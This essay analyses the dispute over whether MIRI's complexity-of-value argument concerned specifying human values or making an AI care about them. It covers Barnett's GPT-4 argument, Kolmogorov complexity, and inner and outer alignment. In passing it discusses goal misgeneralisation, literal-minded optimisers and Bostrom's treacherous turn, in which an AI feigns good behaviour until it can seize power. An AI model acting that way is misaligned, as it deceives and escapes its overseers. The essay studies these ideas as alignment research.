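# Did the complexity-of-value argument say that human values are hard to specify, or hard to make an AI care about?

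## The dispute and the three tasks it turns on

Complexity of value is the thesis that no short description captures everything humans care about. Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, has argued since 2007 that this complexity makes such AI hard to align, meaning hard to build so that it acts in human interests. His readers disagree about whether he meant that it is hard to state human values in a form a machine can use, or hard to make a machine act on them even after somebody has stated them well.

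Yudkowsky and two MIRI colleagues, Nate Soares and Rob Bensinger, answer that the argument was always about what an AI wants. Their most careful critic is Matthew Barnett, then a researcher at the forecasting group Epoch. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023), he argued that MIRI's authors also thought it hard to write an explicit function that scores outcomes as people would, and that the language model GPT-4 goes a long way towards supplying one. He agrees with them that nobody at MIRI expected a superintelligence, an AI far beyond human ability, to be ignorant of what humans value, a point readers often get wrong.

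The texts span almost two decades. Yudkowsky published *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, about an imaginary wish-granting device called the Outcome Pump, in 2007, and *Value is Fragile* in January 2009. MIRI's *Five theses, two lemmas, and a couple of strategic implications* followed in May 2013. In January 2015, MIRI's *New report* announced a paper by Soares on how machines might learn values. The terms "outer alignment" and "inner alignment" date from June 2019. GPT-4 came out in March 2023 and Barnett's post in October. In May 2024, Yudkowsky added a preface to the 2007 essay, complaining that people were misrepresenting it. People were still linking to the essay in forum posts in May 2026.

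### What the complexity thesis claims

The measure behind the thesis is Kolmogorov complexity. For a string of symbols $x$, it is the length of the shortest program that prints $x$:

$$K(x)=\min\{|p| : M(p)=x\}$$

Here $M$ is some fixed computer and $|p|$ is the length of the program $p$. A million zeros have low complexity, because a one-line loop can print them. The results of a million coin tosses almost certainly have high complexity, because no program that prints them is much shorter than the list itself.

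A table could list every possible way for a household robot to tidy a flat, with the owner's verdict beside each. The table would be enormous, but the relevant measure is the length of the code needed to reproduce its verdicts. If the owner cares only about a clear floor, a few lines are enough. If she also minds about the half-finished jigsaw on the carpet, the bills in their odd piles and the chipped mug from her sister, the code needs a separate fact for each, because none follows from the others. Yudkowsky claims in *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* that a program for all the judgements a person would make is finite but long.

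Arbital's *Complexity of value*, a reference entry that Yudkowsky and others last edited in April 2016, appeals to the philosopher William Frankena's list of things people value for their own sake: life, knowledge, beauty, friendship, freedom, novelty and many more. The editors doubt that a page of Python could encode these values. Their doubt is an intuition, and nobody can replace it with a calculation. *Algorithmic Information Theory*, a set of online notes, gives the standard proof that no program computes Kolmogorov complexity, $K$, for arbitrary strings. If one did, a second program could use it to find and print a string whose complexity exceeded the second program's length. This is a contradiction, because a string's complexity is at most the length of any program that prints it.

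The entry also relies on a counting argument. Most strings of 1,000 bytes have no shorter description, because there are far too few short programs to describe them all. The editors put the share that compress to 990 bytes at under 1 in 1,024, though it is nearer one in $2^{80}$, since saving ten bytes means saving 80 bits. But the argument applies to strings picked at random, and human values were produced by evolution. The editors allow that a small program which re-ran whole evolutionary histories might pick them out, but exclude it because it would need an absurd amount of computing. The exclusion is sensible, but it limits the thesis to descriptions somebody could actually use, whereas the textbook definition of $K$ ignores running time.

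Another proviso, which matters more for the dispute, is that Arbital's definition covers only an AI that must do the right thing without looking at humans again after it is built. An instruction to study people and work out what they want might be short, but Yudkowsky calls solutions of that kind "meta" and leaves them outside the thesis. The mathematical counterpart is conditional complexity, $K(x \mid y)$, the length of the shortest program that prints $x$ when it can read $y$. This can be tiny even when $K(x)$ is huge. If the machine can consult the owner, or a good enough model of her, the instruction "ask her" can replace the whole table of tidyings. So the thesis implies that a lot of information has to pass from humans into the machine, but it doesn't settle whether the hard part is collecting that information or making it the machine's goal.

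Fragility of value is a separate thesis. It holds that if an optimiser's version of human values omits or distorts one part, the future it produces can lose most of its value. In *Value is Fragile* Yudkowsky imagines a mind with nearly all human values except boredom, which finds one superb experience and replays it until the end of time, though he adds that not every omission would be so damaging. *Five theses* compares this to a phone number, where dialling nine of the ten digits correctly does not reach somebody 90% similar to the person you wanted. Something can be fragile without being complex, as a phone number is, since ten digits hold only about 33 bits of information. A long shopping list is more complex but less fragile, because losing one item in twenty still leaves most of the shopping. MIRI is inconsistent about how the two theses relate. *Five theses* lists fragility next to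 complexity, while the Arbital entry makes it one of three propositions that together imply complexity.

The orthogonality thesis is a separate claim, about which minds are possible. Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) says that how intelligent an agent is puts almost no limit on what it might ultimately want. Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis* includes a consequence that matters for this dispute, which is that a machine whose only goal is paperclips could predict with extreme accuracy what humans will say about right and wrong without being motivated by it. The thesis doesn't imply that giving a superintelligence a goal of one's choosing is easy in practice, as Bostrom notes in the same paper, or that it is hard. If human values took three lines of code, building a kind machine might be fairly simple even though unkind ones were possible. The complexity of human values is the further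 premise that rules this out. *The Obliqueness Thesis*, by a former MIRI researcher, denies that intelligence and values vary independently, but both sides of the present dispute assume some form of orthogonality.

### Knowing, specifying, instilling

The robot *knows* its owner's values about tidying if it can predict, for any way of tidying the flat, whether she would dislike the result. Somebody has *specified* those values if they have written a scoring function that anyone can run and that ranks tidyings in the order she would. MIRI calls this value identification or value specification. The robot's makers have *instilled* the values if the robot chooses the tidying with the highest score. This task is sometimes called value loading.

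The robot can know without anyone having specified anything. Its predictions may be stored in a neural network where nobody can read them, and if the owner asks, the robot may give no answer or a false one. Barnett counts something as a specification only if people can inspect and use it, so the robot's private understanding doesn't qualify. But if the robot answers reliably, the owner can use its answers as the score. Barnett's argument about language models depends on that step.

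How good the score has to be is a separate question. A score that matches the owner's judgement on a hundred ordinary tidyings may go badly wrong once a planner searches millions of strange ones for the highest score and chooses one in which every object is glued to its shelf. Alignment researchers speak of optimisation pressure, meaning that the harder a system searches, the more errors it finds in whatever it is maximising. Barnett's post describes the task in one place as producing a function that is safe to optimise, but elsewhere counts a solution as adequate if it is about as good as human judgement. It is far from obvious that a function meeting the second standard would be safe to optimise.

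A correct score may also fail to give the robot the right goal. Suppose the engineers have a perfect score and train the robot by rewarding it for tidying that scores highly. In all the training flats, high scores happen to go with bare floors, so the robot learns to clear floors. In the owner's flat, it breaks up the jigsaw and puts it in the box. This would have scored very badly, but the robot no longer uses the score. It may even correctly predict that the owner will be upset.

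In another version of the story, the robot faithfully maximises the score its makers wrote, but the score only counts objects on the floor. The jigsaw goes in the box again. From the doorway, the owner cannot tell whether the score was badly written or the robot never adopted a good one. Readers of MIRI's early essays face the same problem. The essays are full of machines that do something appalling and literal-minded, and because either failure could produce that behaviour, readers have to rely on the author's explanation to tell which one is meant.

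### Utility functions, and the later vocabulary

Most of the older texts describe an AI's goals with a utility function, a rule $U$ that gives every outcome a number. An idealised agent takes the action with the highest expected number:

$$a^{*}=\arg\max_{a}\sum_{o}P(o\mid a)\,U(o)$$

$P(o \mid a)$ is the agent's estimate of how likely outcome $o$ is if it does $a$. Everything the robot knows, including what would upset its owner, is in $P$, while its values are in $U$. Better predictions help the robot get high-$U$ outcomes but don't change $U$, so a robot with a flawless $P$ would foresee its owner's distress exactly and do nothing about it unless distress lowers $U$.

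This picture distinguishes knowing from the other two tasks but blurs the line between those two. If an AI is a program with a slot for $U$, then "writing the utility function" covers specifying, since somebody has to produce $U$, and much of instilling, since the machine pursues whatever is in the slot. An author who thinks this way can discuss at length the difficulty of giving an AI the right utility function without choosing between the readings that people now dispute. People have kept talking about utility functions even though goals are no longer written by hand. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) observes that current methods of training models on human feedback still assume that a reward or utility function represents human preferences well, which some critics dispute.

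Most people now divide the problem using two terms from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019), a paper that MIRI supported. In machine learning, engineers choose a training objective, and an algorithm adjusts the system until it does well by that objective. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that the resulting system will sometimes search among possible plans for ones that rate highly on a criterion of its own. Outer alignment means matching the training objective to what the programmers intend, and inner alignment means matching the system's own criterion to the training objective. In their toy example, an agent is rewarded for reaching the door of a maze, and every door in training is red, so training doesn't distinguish "reach the door" from "reach something red". In a maze with blue doors and red clutter, the agent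 may navigate skillfully to the clutter, which is the same defect as in the robot that learned to bare floors.

In texts from 2007 or 2013, specifying values corresponds only loosely to outer alignment, and instilling them only loosely to inner alignment, though people in the 2023 exchange often equate them. A hand-programmed AI has no training objective for its goals to drift away from, so it has no inner alignment problem in the strict sense. In *Five theses*, Yudkowsky worried about whether a goal system would survive a billion rounds of self-modification, a difficulty about motivation that the 2019 terms do not cover. Outer alignment can also require less than specifying human values, since engineers might choose a training objective that rewards only deference to the operators.

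Some researchers doubt the split between outer and inner alignment even for modern systems. Alex Turner, in *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems*, quotes the alignment researcher Paul Christiano as saying that one can't in general look at a system and label its parts outer and inner. Christiano uses the terms mostly for a two-step plan that starts by developing a good objective. Turner thinks that making an agent match its training objective exactly might be harder than alignment as a whole. The meaning of "inner alignment" has also broadened. *Large Language Model Alignment* (2023), a survey, first presents it as whether a system robustly fulfils the objective it has, and then gives the 2019 definition. Calling a passage from 2009 "about inner alignment" therefore risks assuming an answer to the dispute.

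### The readings to be tested

On the *specification only* reading, MIRI's authors thought that the difficulty lay in stating what we want, and that a machine with the right function would do the right thing. A text supports this reading only if it places the difficulty in the wish, the code or the function, and also indicates that a correct one would be enough. An obedient maximiser in a thought experiment does not establish the second part, because authors often assume obedience to isolate some other problem.

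*Motivation only* is close to what Yudkowsky, Soares and Bensinger say they meant. The best evidence for this reading would be an author's statement that the main difficulty would remain even if the builders had a correct and usable function. People constantly quote remarks that a superintelligence would understand us perfectly well, but these are not enough, because they show only that the author did not think *knowing* was hard. Long discussions of how to write or learn the function count against this reading, unless the author calls that part minor.

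Barnett's own reading is that MIRI's authors thought human values were hard to specify and, separately, hard to make an AI care about. The best support would be a single text that names both problems and treats each as serious. For instance, Soares and Fallenstein, in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, give "Value Specification" its own section, apart from those on reliable and error-tolerant agent designs, which at least shows that they regarded it as a distinct problem. A collection of texts is weaker evidence than it looks, because three people writing over a decade could write one essay about wishes and another about motives without any of them having held both views.

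One version of the *motivation only* reading is easy to mistake for *both*. In the 2023 exchange, Bensinger argued that complexity multiplies the difficulty of instilling the right preferences, because the more information human values contain, the more has to end up in the AI's goals, and ordinary learning will not put it there. This argument depends on complexity even if human values are easy to write down. Distinguishing it from Barnett's reading requires knowing whether an author thinks the information is hard to obtain or only hard to put into the AI's goals, which a sentence about "programming the AI's utility function" usually doesn't make clear.

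## The claim that language models now specify human values

Barnett published *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* in October 2023 on LessWrong, the online forum that also hosts Yudkowsky's early essays. He starts with two ways somebody can fail to follow your instructions. The instructions may leave out part of what you meant, or the person may not want to obey them, however well you word them. Barnett contends that writers at MIRI expected both kinds of failure from AI, and that GPT-4 is evidence that they overestimated how hard it is to avoid the first.

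### From MIRI's old worry to GPT-4

Barnett's historical premise is that MIRI's writers treated value identification as hard and as an important part of alignment. He supports it with two talks, a paper by Soares and several Arbital entries. He guesses that they thought so because they expected machines to understand ordinary language only shortly before overtaking us, which would leave no time to use that understanding to build a safe one. In 2010, Yudkowsky answered "Well said" to somebody's remark that controlling Earth's destiny was only modestly harder than understanding an English sentence. Bensinger has since conceded that he and Yudkowsky didn't expect the language skills of GPT-3 or GPT-4 so early. If Barnett's guess is right, MIRI was wrong about the order in which abilities would arrive. But the 2010 remark is about understanding English, so it is weak evidence of what anyone thought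 about values.

The next premise is that identifying values is a different task from understanding them. Barnett's post defines identifying values as specifying an explicit function whose evaluations of outcomes fairly accurately match those of ordinary people. In principle, engineers could connect such a function to a general-purpose maximiser and get a benevolent AI. Barnett admits that he found no short, crisp definition in MIRI's writing, so he pieced his together from an Arbital entry and MIRI's research agenda. This weakens his argument that GPT-4 nearly does what MIRI called hard, because the description of that task is partly his own.

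Barnett also requires the function to be legible, and it isn't obvious that GPT-4 qualifies. Nobody can read its values off its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. A commenter on an earlier version of the argument imagined an AI whose grasp of human values sits in 4,000 unlabelled nodes out of a trillion, and said those nodes don't help unless something connects them to the AI's motivation. Barnett replied that he didn't have a search for nodes in mind, and that the function is what you get by asking GPT-4 what to do in your situation. People can therefore run the function and check its answers, but they can't see how it reaches them. That may be enough for his purposes, though "writing down a utility function" suggests something closer to an explicit formula.

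His evidence about GPT-4 is informal, and he ran no test. He reports that it generally gives reasonable answers to ethical questions and does what you intended rather than what you literally said. He thinks its moral judgement is close to an average person's, at least in text, and that it is probably "on a path towards" an adequate solution. He expected that people would soon be able to ask a successor that handled more than text whether an outcome was good or bad, and use its answers as the scoring function. He offered to bet against anyone who doubted that near-future systems would tell good outcomes from bad about as reliably as humans. He also predicted that these systems wouldn't fail dramatically at filling a cauldron, a task Soares had borrowed from Disney's *Fantasia*, where Mickey Mouse's enchanted broom takes the order so literally that it floods the room.

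Barnett treats two different observations about GPT-4 as one. Its answers about outcomes are evidence that it can serve as a scoring function. Its tendency to carry out instructions as intended is evidence about its behavior, which bears on whether anyone has instilled the right goals in it. A model could judge outcomes well without acting on those judgments. The second observation became more important in later versions of the argument, as described below.

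From all this Barnett concludes that value identification is easier than MIRI portrayed it, and that its authors should therefore probably think alignment as a whole is easier than they used to. How much easier depends on how they divided the difficulty in the first place. Suppose a good outcome needs a good specification, with probability $s$, and then a way of instilling it, with probability $i$:

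$$P(\text{good outcome}) = s \times i$$

Someone who put $s$ at 0.5 and $i$ at 0.02 gave humanity a 1% chance. If they raise $s$ to 0.9 because of GPT-4, the chance becomes 1.8%. The numbers are invented, but they show how Barnett could be right that the news is good while a pessimist whose concern was always $i$ remains almost as pessimistic. A commenter who broadly agreed with Barnett made a similar point, saying that he had dealt with part of number 24 on Yudkowsky's list of 43 reasons to expect AI to kill everyone.

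Barnett also concludes in the post that the complexity of value "pretty much just tells us" that an AI must learn human values, because programmers can't write them in by hand. In his view, it rules out extremely naive approaches but reveals little about whether alignment is hard, especially when engineers train neural networks instead of programming goals directly. If that's correct, the complexity thesis could be entirely true and still matter much less than MIRI supposed. But this conclusion doesn't follow from the premises about GPT-4. It also needs an answer to Bensinger's argument that complex values are harder to instil even after somebody has specified them, and Barnett did not offer one until 2024.

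### Claims he does not make

Barnett added a warning at the top of the post that he is not claiming that MIRI thought AIs would fail to understand human values, and he asks readers not to take that away from the post. He also says he isn't arguing that GPT-4 cares about maximising human value.

He also doesn't say that alignment is solved. In the thread under *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, he told a commenter who seemed to read him that way that he had avoided arguing that alignment was easy, partly because inner alignment seemed to him the hard part. He thought solving it completely would probably require at least solving mechanistic interpretability, which means working out what a neural network's internal parts compute, and he didn't think researchers were close. He also doesn't dispute that human value is fragile. He says an AI with every human value except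 the objection to murder could still be catastrophic, but he regards that as a separate argument from the one about complexity.

These concessions put Barnett closer to the people he was criticising than the tone of the exchange suggests. In 2023 he agreed with them that getting an AI to care about human values was harder than specifying those values. He disagreed about whether they had always thought so, and about how much credit to give for progress on specifying them.

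### The hundred-line program

Many readers found the post confusing, and Barnett added a link at the top to a summary by the LessWrong user Linch, saying he largely agreed with it. Linch begins with a range of possibilities. At one end, a fairly simple mathematical statement might capture human values and still work in unfamiliar conditions. At the other, capturing them might require simulating many people in constant moral deliberation, and one small error would ruin everything. Linch says a sensible person in 2000 should have been very unsure where in this range the truth lay.

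Suppose somebody had told you in 2000 that a 100-line Python program specified human values perfectly. You should have concluded that human values aren't very complex. If you also knew how to make an AI pursue a given objective, you could train a superintelligence to optimise for the program's output, and it would have human values. If you didn't know how, the program wouldn't be enough, because the AI might optimise for something else that happened to fit the training data.

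Linch then says that we have had that program since 2023, if we relax a few of the requirements. The program is a subset of GPT-4's weights rather than 100 lines. Its understanding of human values is imperfect, but roughly what a person at the 85th percentile could come up with. It also withstands almost all disturbances that occur in practice, as long as nobody is trying to break it. Linch infers that human values are probably not much more complex than GPT-4 and may be much simpler, since GPT-4 also contains a lot of other knowledge.

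The inference about complexity depends on the first relaxation, and there the analogy is weak. A hundred lines of Python might come to 4,000 characters, or 32,000 bits. If GPT-4's weights $W$ can produce a set of verdicts $V$, then

$$K(V)\le |W|+c$$

where $|W|$ is the size of the weights in bits and $c$ is the length of the code that runs them and asks the questions. This only puts a ceiling on the complexity of $V$, and the ceiling is very high. One of the people who replied to Linch estimated that GPT-4 is about 1,000 times the size of the human genome. The genome has about three billion letters at two bits each, so on that estimate GPT-4 is nearly 200 million times the size of the imagined program. A ceiling like that is compatible with Yudkowsky's claim that the full description is finite but long.

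The same commenter argued that GPT-4's success should not have surprised Yudkowsky. His early writing traces human values to evolution working through the genome, which implies that specifying them takes far less information than the genome holds. He should therefore expect a model much larger than the genome to represent them well, and be surprised only if a much smaller one did. The commenter doubted Yudkowsky's theory on other grounds, but accepted that GPT-4 was weak evidence that human values are less complex than GPT-4 itself.

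Linch's inference has another gap. $V$ is a set of verdicts about as good as a thoughtful person's, and Linch infers from the existence of a good description that a perfect one shouldn't be very complex either. That may be right, but a short program can often reproduce most of a pattern while the last few exceptions take far more space to describe than the rest. The jigsaw and the chipped mug were exceptions of that kind.

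Barnett's reaction to the summary makes most of this less damaging to him. He said that the simplicity of human values was never a large part of his post, and that what mattered was having an explicit, easily computed representation of them that engineers could use, for instance in reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that rewards a model for answers people prefer. The relevant step in Linch's story, training a superintelligence on the program's output, works equally well whether the program is 100 lines long or fills a data centre, provided that someone can run it.

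Another commenter under the post put this more briefly, saying that on Barnett's view all you need is a piece of code that says "and now call GPT and ask it what's good". Barnett accepted this as a reasonably accurate summary. In the notation of the previous section, $K(V)$ may be enormous while $K(V\mid W)$, the length of the instructions needed once GPT-4 is available, is tiny. The information about human values is already in a machine, mostly as a by-product of learning to predict text, without anyone having written a theory of what people want. This leaves open whether the result would be good enough for a powerful optimiser, and Linch's proviso that nobody is trying to break it excludes the cases where that question is hardest.

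### Ordinary judgement or ideal judgement

Barnett anticipated the objection that human-level moral judgement was never going to be enough. He calls a higher standard unreasonable and inconsistent with the one implicit in MIRI's essays. He cites the passage in *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* about the information needed to describe all the judgements *you* would make. He reads it as saying that the judgements are already in your brain and that the problem is to get them into the wish. On this reading, the standard is your actual judgement, not the better judgement of an idealised version of you.

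Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) is Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI should aim at what humanity would want if it knew more and had reflected further. In a footnote to *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Barnett treats this apparent demand for ideal judgement mostly as an aspiration for a world in which every part of alignment has been solved. He cites a later statement by Yudkowsky, who wrote that in calling alignment lethally difficult he meant that we weren't on course even for an AI that would refrain from killing practically everybody, not that the difficulty lay in matching exact human values.

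In the spring, a commenter had already told Barnett that GPT-4 did well on familiar situations, but that people at MIRI would want to know what utopia an AI would build. The commenter cited Yudkowsky's example of a mind without boredom as a sign that MIRI had always had such remote cases in mind. Barnett thought this was moving the goalposts, since hardly any humans could say how to build a utopia either. He added that an AI that followed common-sense morality wouldn't try to build one straight away, because it would work out with other people what sort of future they want before doing anything drastic and irreversible.

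Barnett seems to be right about whose judgement counts in the 2007 essay. Even the boredom example is less of a problem for him than the commenter thought. Almost anyone, if asked, would say that one experience on a loop is a terrible use of the universe, so the judgement doesn't require ideal wisdom. The example calls for a function that still gives this ordinary answer when the case is extreme.

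His quotations don't establish how reliable the function has to be. The passage about wishes describes the content of the judgements, but doesn't specify how many errors a copy can contain before a strong optimiser exploits them. Yudkowsky's remark about survival sets a low standard for the outcome, without establishing how accurate the function must be to meet it.

### Does the history matter?

Barnett says it doesn't really matter whether MIRI's arguments from ten years ago were mistaken, and that its current arguments matter far more. He says he writes about the old ones anyway because he wants people to interpret them accurately and to acknowledge when the evidence has changed.

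A stronger reason than either is that nobody can yet test a forecast about superintelligence, and most people can't check the reasoning behind it, so they have to rely partly on the forecasters' track record. If MIRI's authors misjudged a problem they had studied for years, that is some reason to trust their present estimates less. Barnett made a version of this argument in October 2024, when he told Yudkowsky that if Yudkowsky had made specific predictions about how well people could supervise AI systems, they would largely have turned out worse than Paul Christiano's. Barnett was guessing, because as far as he knew Yudkowsky had never made such predictions.

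But the record can count against MIRI only if MIRI really made the error, which depends on what the old texts meant. Anyone who cites value identification as a failed prediction has already accepted Barnett's interpretation of those texts, so the wording of essays from 2007 still matters even to people who otherwise care only about what happens next.

### Earlier and later versions

Barnett made a shorter version of the argument in the spring of 2023. He concluded that MIRI had thought both specifying and instilling values would be hard, that MIRI's critics often caricatured it, and that complexity shows only that an AI must learn values. He also asked what the point of making a fuss about complexity had been if nobody expected value identification to be hard, a question that does not appear in the October post. Bensinger's argument about instilling values is one possible answer.

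Another critic, posting as Gallabytes in the thread under the October post, made a different charge, that Yudkowsky had "very clearly" expected AIs not to understand human concepts and preferences until just before superintelligence, or after it. This concerns when an AI would come to *know* human values. It resembles Barnett's guess about MIRI's reasons, but it leaves out the demand for a usable function, and that demand distinguishes Barnett's thesis from the caricature he warns against.

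After publication, Barnett edited the post to put more emphasis on behaviour. One passage, as a commenter had quoted it earlier, mentioned only asking GPT-4 to tell valuable outcomes from others. By May 2024, it also said that GPT-4 "literally executes your intended instructions in practice". In a later short post, Barnett complained that people kept explaining to him the difference between understanding and caring. He said he was claiming that language models actually do what we want. By default, he wrote, they let people shut them down, and they don't pursue long-term goals unless somebody trains them to. A commenter replied that Bostrom had predicted good behaviour from AIs too weak to seize power, followed by a "treacherous turn" once they were strong enough. Barnett answered that this would be a valid rebuttal only if the models at the time were pretending, which he didn't believe.

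This is a bolder claim than the one about a scoring function, because it concerns how AIs act. In October 2024, Barnett also argued that specifying values would help with instilling them. Given a transparent function that reliably rates states of the world, he said, an AI would need to care only about *that function*, which is simple to point to however complicated its contents. On this view, a good specification almost completely avoids the difficulty that complexity creates for making an AI care, whereas the 2023 post had said only that it solved a separate problem. If he is right, he has an answer to Bensinger, though he still needs a way to make the AI care about the function and not about whatever produces its ratings.

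About a year after publication, Barnett agreed with another user, Seth Herd, that the post had been "important but not well executed", and said he had been careless with his language. In the same comment, he restated one of his main ideas without the scoring function. He said people on LessWrong around 2015 commonly believed that designers would give an AI a goal, that the AI would follow it exactly, and that some subtle flaw in the goal would lead to disaster. He thinks this worry was misguided as applied to language models, because they usually carry out instructions as the user meant them.

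Barnett's restatement is easier to follow than his 2023 post, but it describes a different belief. The post said that writers at MIRI thought it hard both to specify human values and to make an AI care about them. The restatement describes people who assume that an AI will follow its goal exactly, and who therefore worry only about specifying the goal. It is also harder to check against any particular text, because it attributes the belief to a whole community, while the post named and quoted three people.

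Some of Barnett's supporters went further than he did. One LessWrong reviewer of the post wrote that in 2007 "we" had thought it *impossible* to extract approximate human values safely into a convenient form, because only a superintelligence could do it and a superintelligence would kill us. The reviewer called GPT-4 conclusive evidence that this was wrong. Barnett had said only that the task was thought "hard", and had called GPT-4 evidence of progress on a problem he didn't think was completely solved.

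## What the early essays say, 2007 to 2013

The texts that Barnett and MIRI's authors argue over predate language models that could usefully answer questions about right and wrong. Yudkowsky wrote five of the six main ones, and two of his colleagues wrote the other. The texts differ more than either side's summaries suggest on how much the machine knows, where things go wrong, and what the author thinks its builders should do instead.

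### The Outcome Pump

*The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* is about a pocket device containing a tiny time machine, which keeps resetting time until a chosen outcome happens. Its user can also ask for more or less of something, by giving each outcome $o$ a probability $r(o)$ that the device will reset if $o$ occurs. If $P(o)$ is how likely the outcome was to begin with, its new probability is

$$P'(o)=\frac{P(o)\,(1-r(o))}{\sum_{x}P(x)\,(1-r(x))}$$

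In Yudkowsky's example, someone flips a fair coin, and the machine has a 99% chance of resetting time if it lands heads and a 1% chance if it lands tails. This shifts the odds from even to 99 to 1 in favour of tails. Asking for something too improbable breaks the machine.

The Pump ranks outcomes using $r$, but unlike an agent that maximises expected utility, it has no beliefs, because $P$ is how the physical world behaves. It doesn't take instructions in English, and it can't understand anything, so it can't misunderstand its user.

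In the story, the user sits in a wheelchair outside a burning building with his elderly mother inside. He holds up a photograph of her head and shoulders, which the Pump's scanners match to her and extend to the rest of her body. He then sets the Pump to make a reset less likely the farther she gets from the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and hurls her body into the air. The Pump also has an Emergency Regret Button, and it resets almost every future in which the user presses it, which ought to spare him any outcome he badly regrets. As he reaches for the button, a burning beam flattens him. A future in which he can't press the button avoids that reset, so the Pump produces this outcome without trying to defend itself.

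If the user forbids outcomes that scatter the building's materials too widely, his mother instead falls from a second-storey window and breaks her neck. The Open-Source Wish Project drafted wishes in the style of a contract, and Yudkowsky parodies it with a long wish that rules out explosions, crumbling walls and waiting until a rescue worker can carry out the corpse. No such list is long enough, because the user cares about far more than his mother's position. He would rather have a fireman lead her out than have a giant purple monster seize her, but he would choose the monster over leaving her in the fire. He would accept the death of the family dog to save her, but would prefer to avoid it. He might hesitate if saving her meant losing every copy of Bach's Little Fugue in G minor. His brain works out each of these judgments by looking at where a plan leads, rather than storing them in advance.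 A list of patches is an attempt to replace that process with a table of its results.

So the story is about what a goal has to contain. It can't be about a machine too stupid to know what people want, as Yudkowsky pointed out in 2024. But the failure happens when the user states the goal, so it is a failure to specify values. "You failed to ask for what you really wanted," Yudkowsky writes, and the Pump carries out the request exactly. Instilling values takes no effort, because the Pump acts on whatever function its user enters. That obedience is part of the set-up, though, so it is weak evidence that Yudkowsky expected real machines to be obedient.

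Yudkowsky's remedy, however, sounds like a claim about what the genie wants. He sorts genies into those you can safely tell to do what you should wish for, those for whom no wish is safe, and those too weak or unintelligent to matter. The Pump is in the second group. He concludes that "there is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality," and that a safe genie must have the values that led you to make the wish, which makes the wish itself unnecessary. But he doesn't explain how anybody would make such a genie. If its builders have to write the whole morality into it, they face a larger version of the problem that the man with the photograph faced.

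In 2007 Yudkowsky also moved from one kind of genie to another without remarking on the difference, which later turned out to matter. A genie told to do what you should wish for might have no human values of its own and only consult a good model of you. A genie that shares all your criteria of judgement has your whole morality among its own goals. Both need the information about what you value, but the first genie's goal could be short. Barnett's argument depends on the first kind of genie being enough.

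### Smiling faces

In 2001, the computer scientist Bill Hibbard proposed a way to build machines whose basic emotion was love for all humans. Relatively simple machines would learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then hard-wire the result into more complex machines as their innate values, so that they were rewarded for human happiness and penalised for unhappiness. In a book chapter on AI and global risk, Yudkowsky asked whether the recogniser would put a tiny picture of a smiley face in the same class as a smiling person. If so, a superintelligence might fill the galaxy with molecular smiley faces.

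Hibbard found this absurd. *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, a later essay that discusses the exchange, quotes his complaint that Yudkowsky had imagined an AI intelligent enough to control the galaxy but unable to tell a tiny smiley from a human face. In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard added that Yudkowsky had confused reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, with one kind of neural network. He said reinforcement learning is only a framework that separates a machine's motives from its means of achieving them.

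That separation helps Yudkowsky more than it helps Hibbard. If motives and means are separate, the part of the machine that plans can be highly intelligent while the part that scores smiles still relies on what the simple machines learned. The contradiction Hibbard points to arises only if the planning part improves the scoring part, and nothing in his 2001 proposal would make it do so. His better reply was that by the time anyone could build a superintelligence, engineers could also build a hard-wired recogniser more accurate than any human.

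Yudkowsky set out to answer that reply in *Magical Categories*, an essay from August 2008. He tells a story, which he says may not be true, about a neural network that the US Army wanted for spotting camouflaged tanks. Researchers trained it on 50 photographs of tanks among trees and 50 of trees alone, and it then correctly classified all 100 new photographs. In the Pentagon's tests it did no better than chance. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny ones, and the network had learned to recognise the weather.

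The general problem is that examples leave open nearly everything. A black-and-white image 256 pixels on a side has 65,536 pixels, so there are $N=2^{65{,}536}$ possible images and $2^{N}$ ways to divide them into smiles and non-smiles. Each new labelled image rules out half of the divisions still in play, so that after $k$ images

$$2^{N-k}$$

remain. What the machine concludes about the rest depends on its inductive bias, its built-in tendency to prefer some patterns over others. Yudkowsky gives a small case with eleven labelled items, three smiles among frowns, cats, a boat and a car. As a superintelligence, the machine meets eleven more, including galaxies, nanofactories and two molecular smileys. There are $2^{11}$, or 2,048, ways to sort these, and all of them fit the training labels. Counting the molecular smileys as smiles fits as well as leaving them out.

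The counting argument applies equally to cats and boats, which neural networks learn to recognise quite well, so Yudkowsky needs another reason to think that "smile" is a harder concept than "cat". He argues that the boundary of "smile" depends on what people want. Hibbard is sure a molecular smiley isn't a smile because he doesn't want an AI to make any, but someone sorting artworks might say that the Mona Lisa is smiling. Yudkowsky's other example is Terri Schiavo, a severely brain-damaged American woman. A machine couldn't learn whether switching off her life support was murder from labelled photographs of living and dead people from ancient Greece, because nobody labelling them would have needed to consider the questions her case raises.

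#### Learning, specifying or instilling?

Any failure to learn here happens early, when the simple machines put the boundary of "smile" in the wrong place because the photographs allow it. The superintelligence they later become part of could have a perfect model of what Hibbard meant and still pursue the category its makers gave it. But Yudkowsky doesn't say this in the essay. He writes about how a superintelligence might "classify" molecular smileys, and because "classify" can describe beliefs as well as goals, readers had some reason to think he expected the superintelligence to be confused about smiles.

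There is better evidence for a failure to specify. Friendly AI is Yudkowsky's term for an advanced AI that reliably does good. He writes that "the real problem of Friendly AI is one of communication", though novices imagine it as forcing the AI to do what you want against its own desires. The builders have to convey the boundaries of categories like "good", which no set of labelled examples can fully mark out. He also remarks that people underestimate how hard it is to describe a concept directly, and refers the reader to the essay about the Outcome Pump. So the year after he wrote that essay, he was citing it as an argument about describing what you want. That deserves more weight than anyone's recollection sixteen years later, although a remark in brackets isn't a full account of what he meant.

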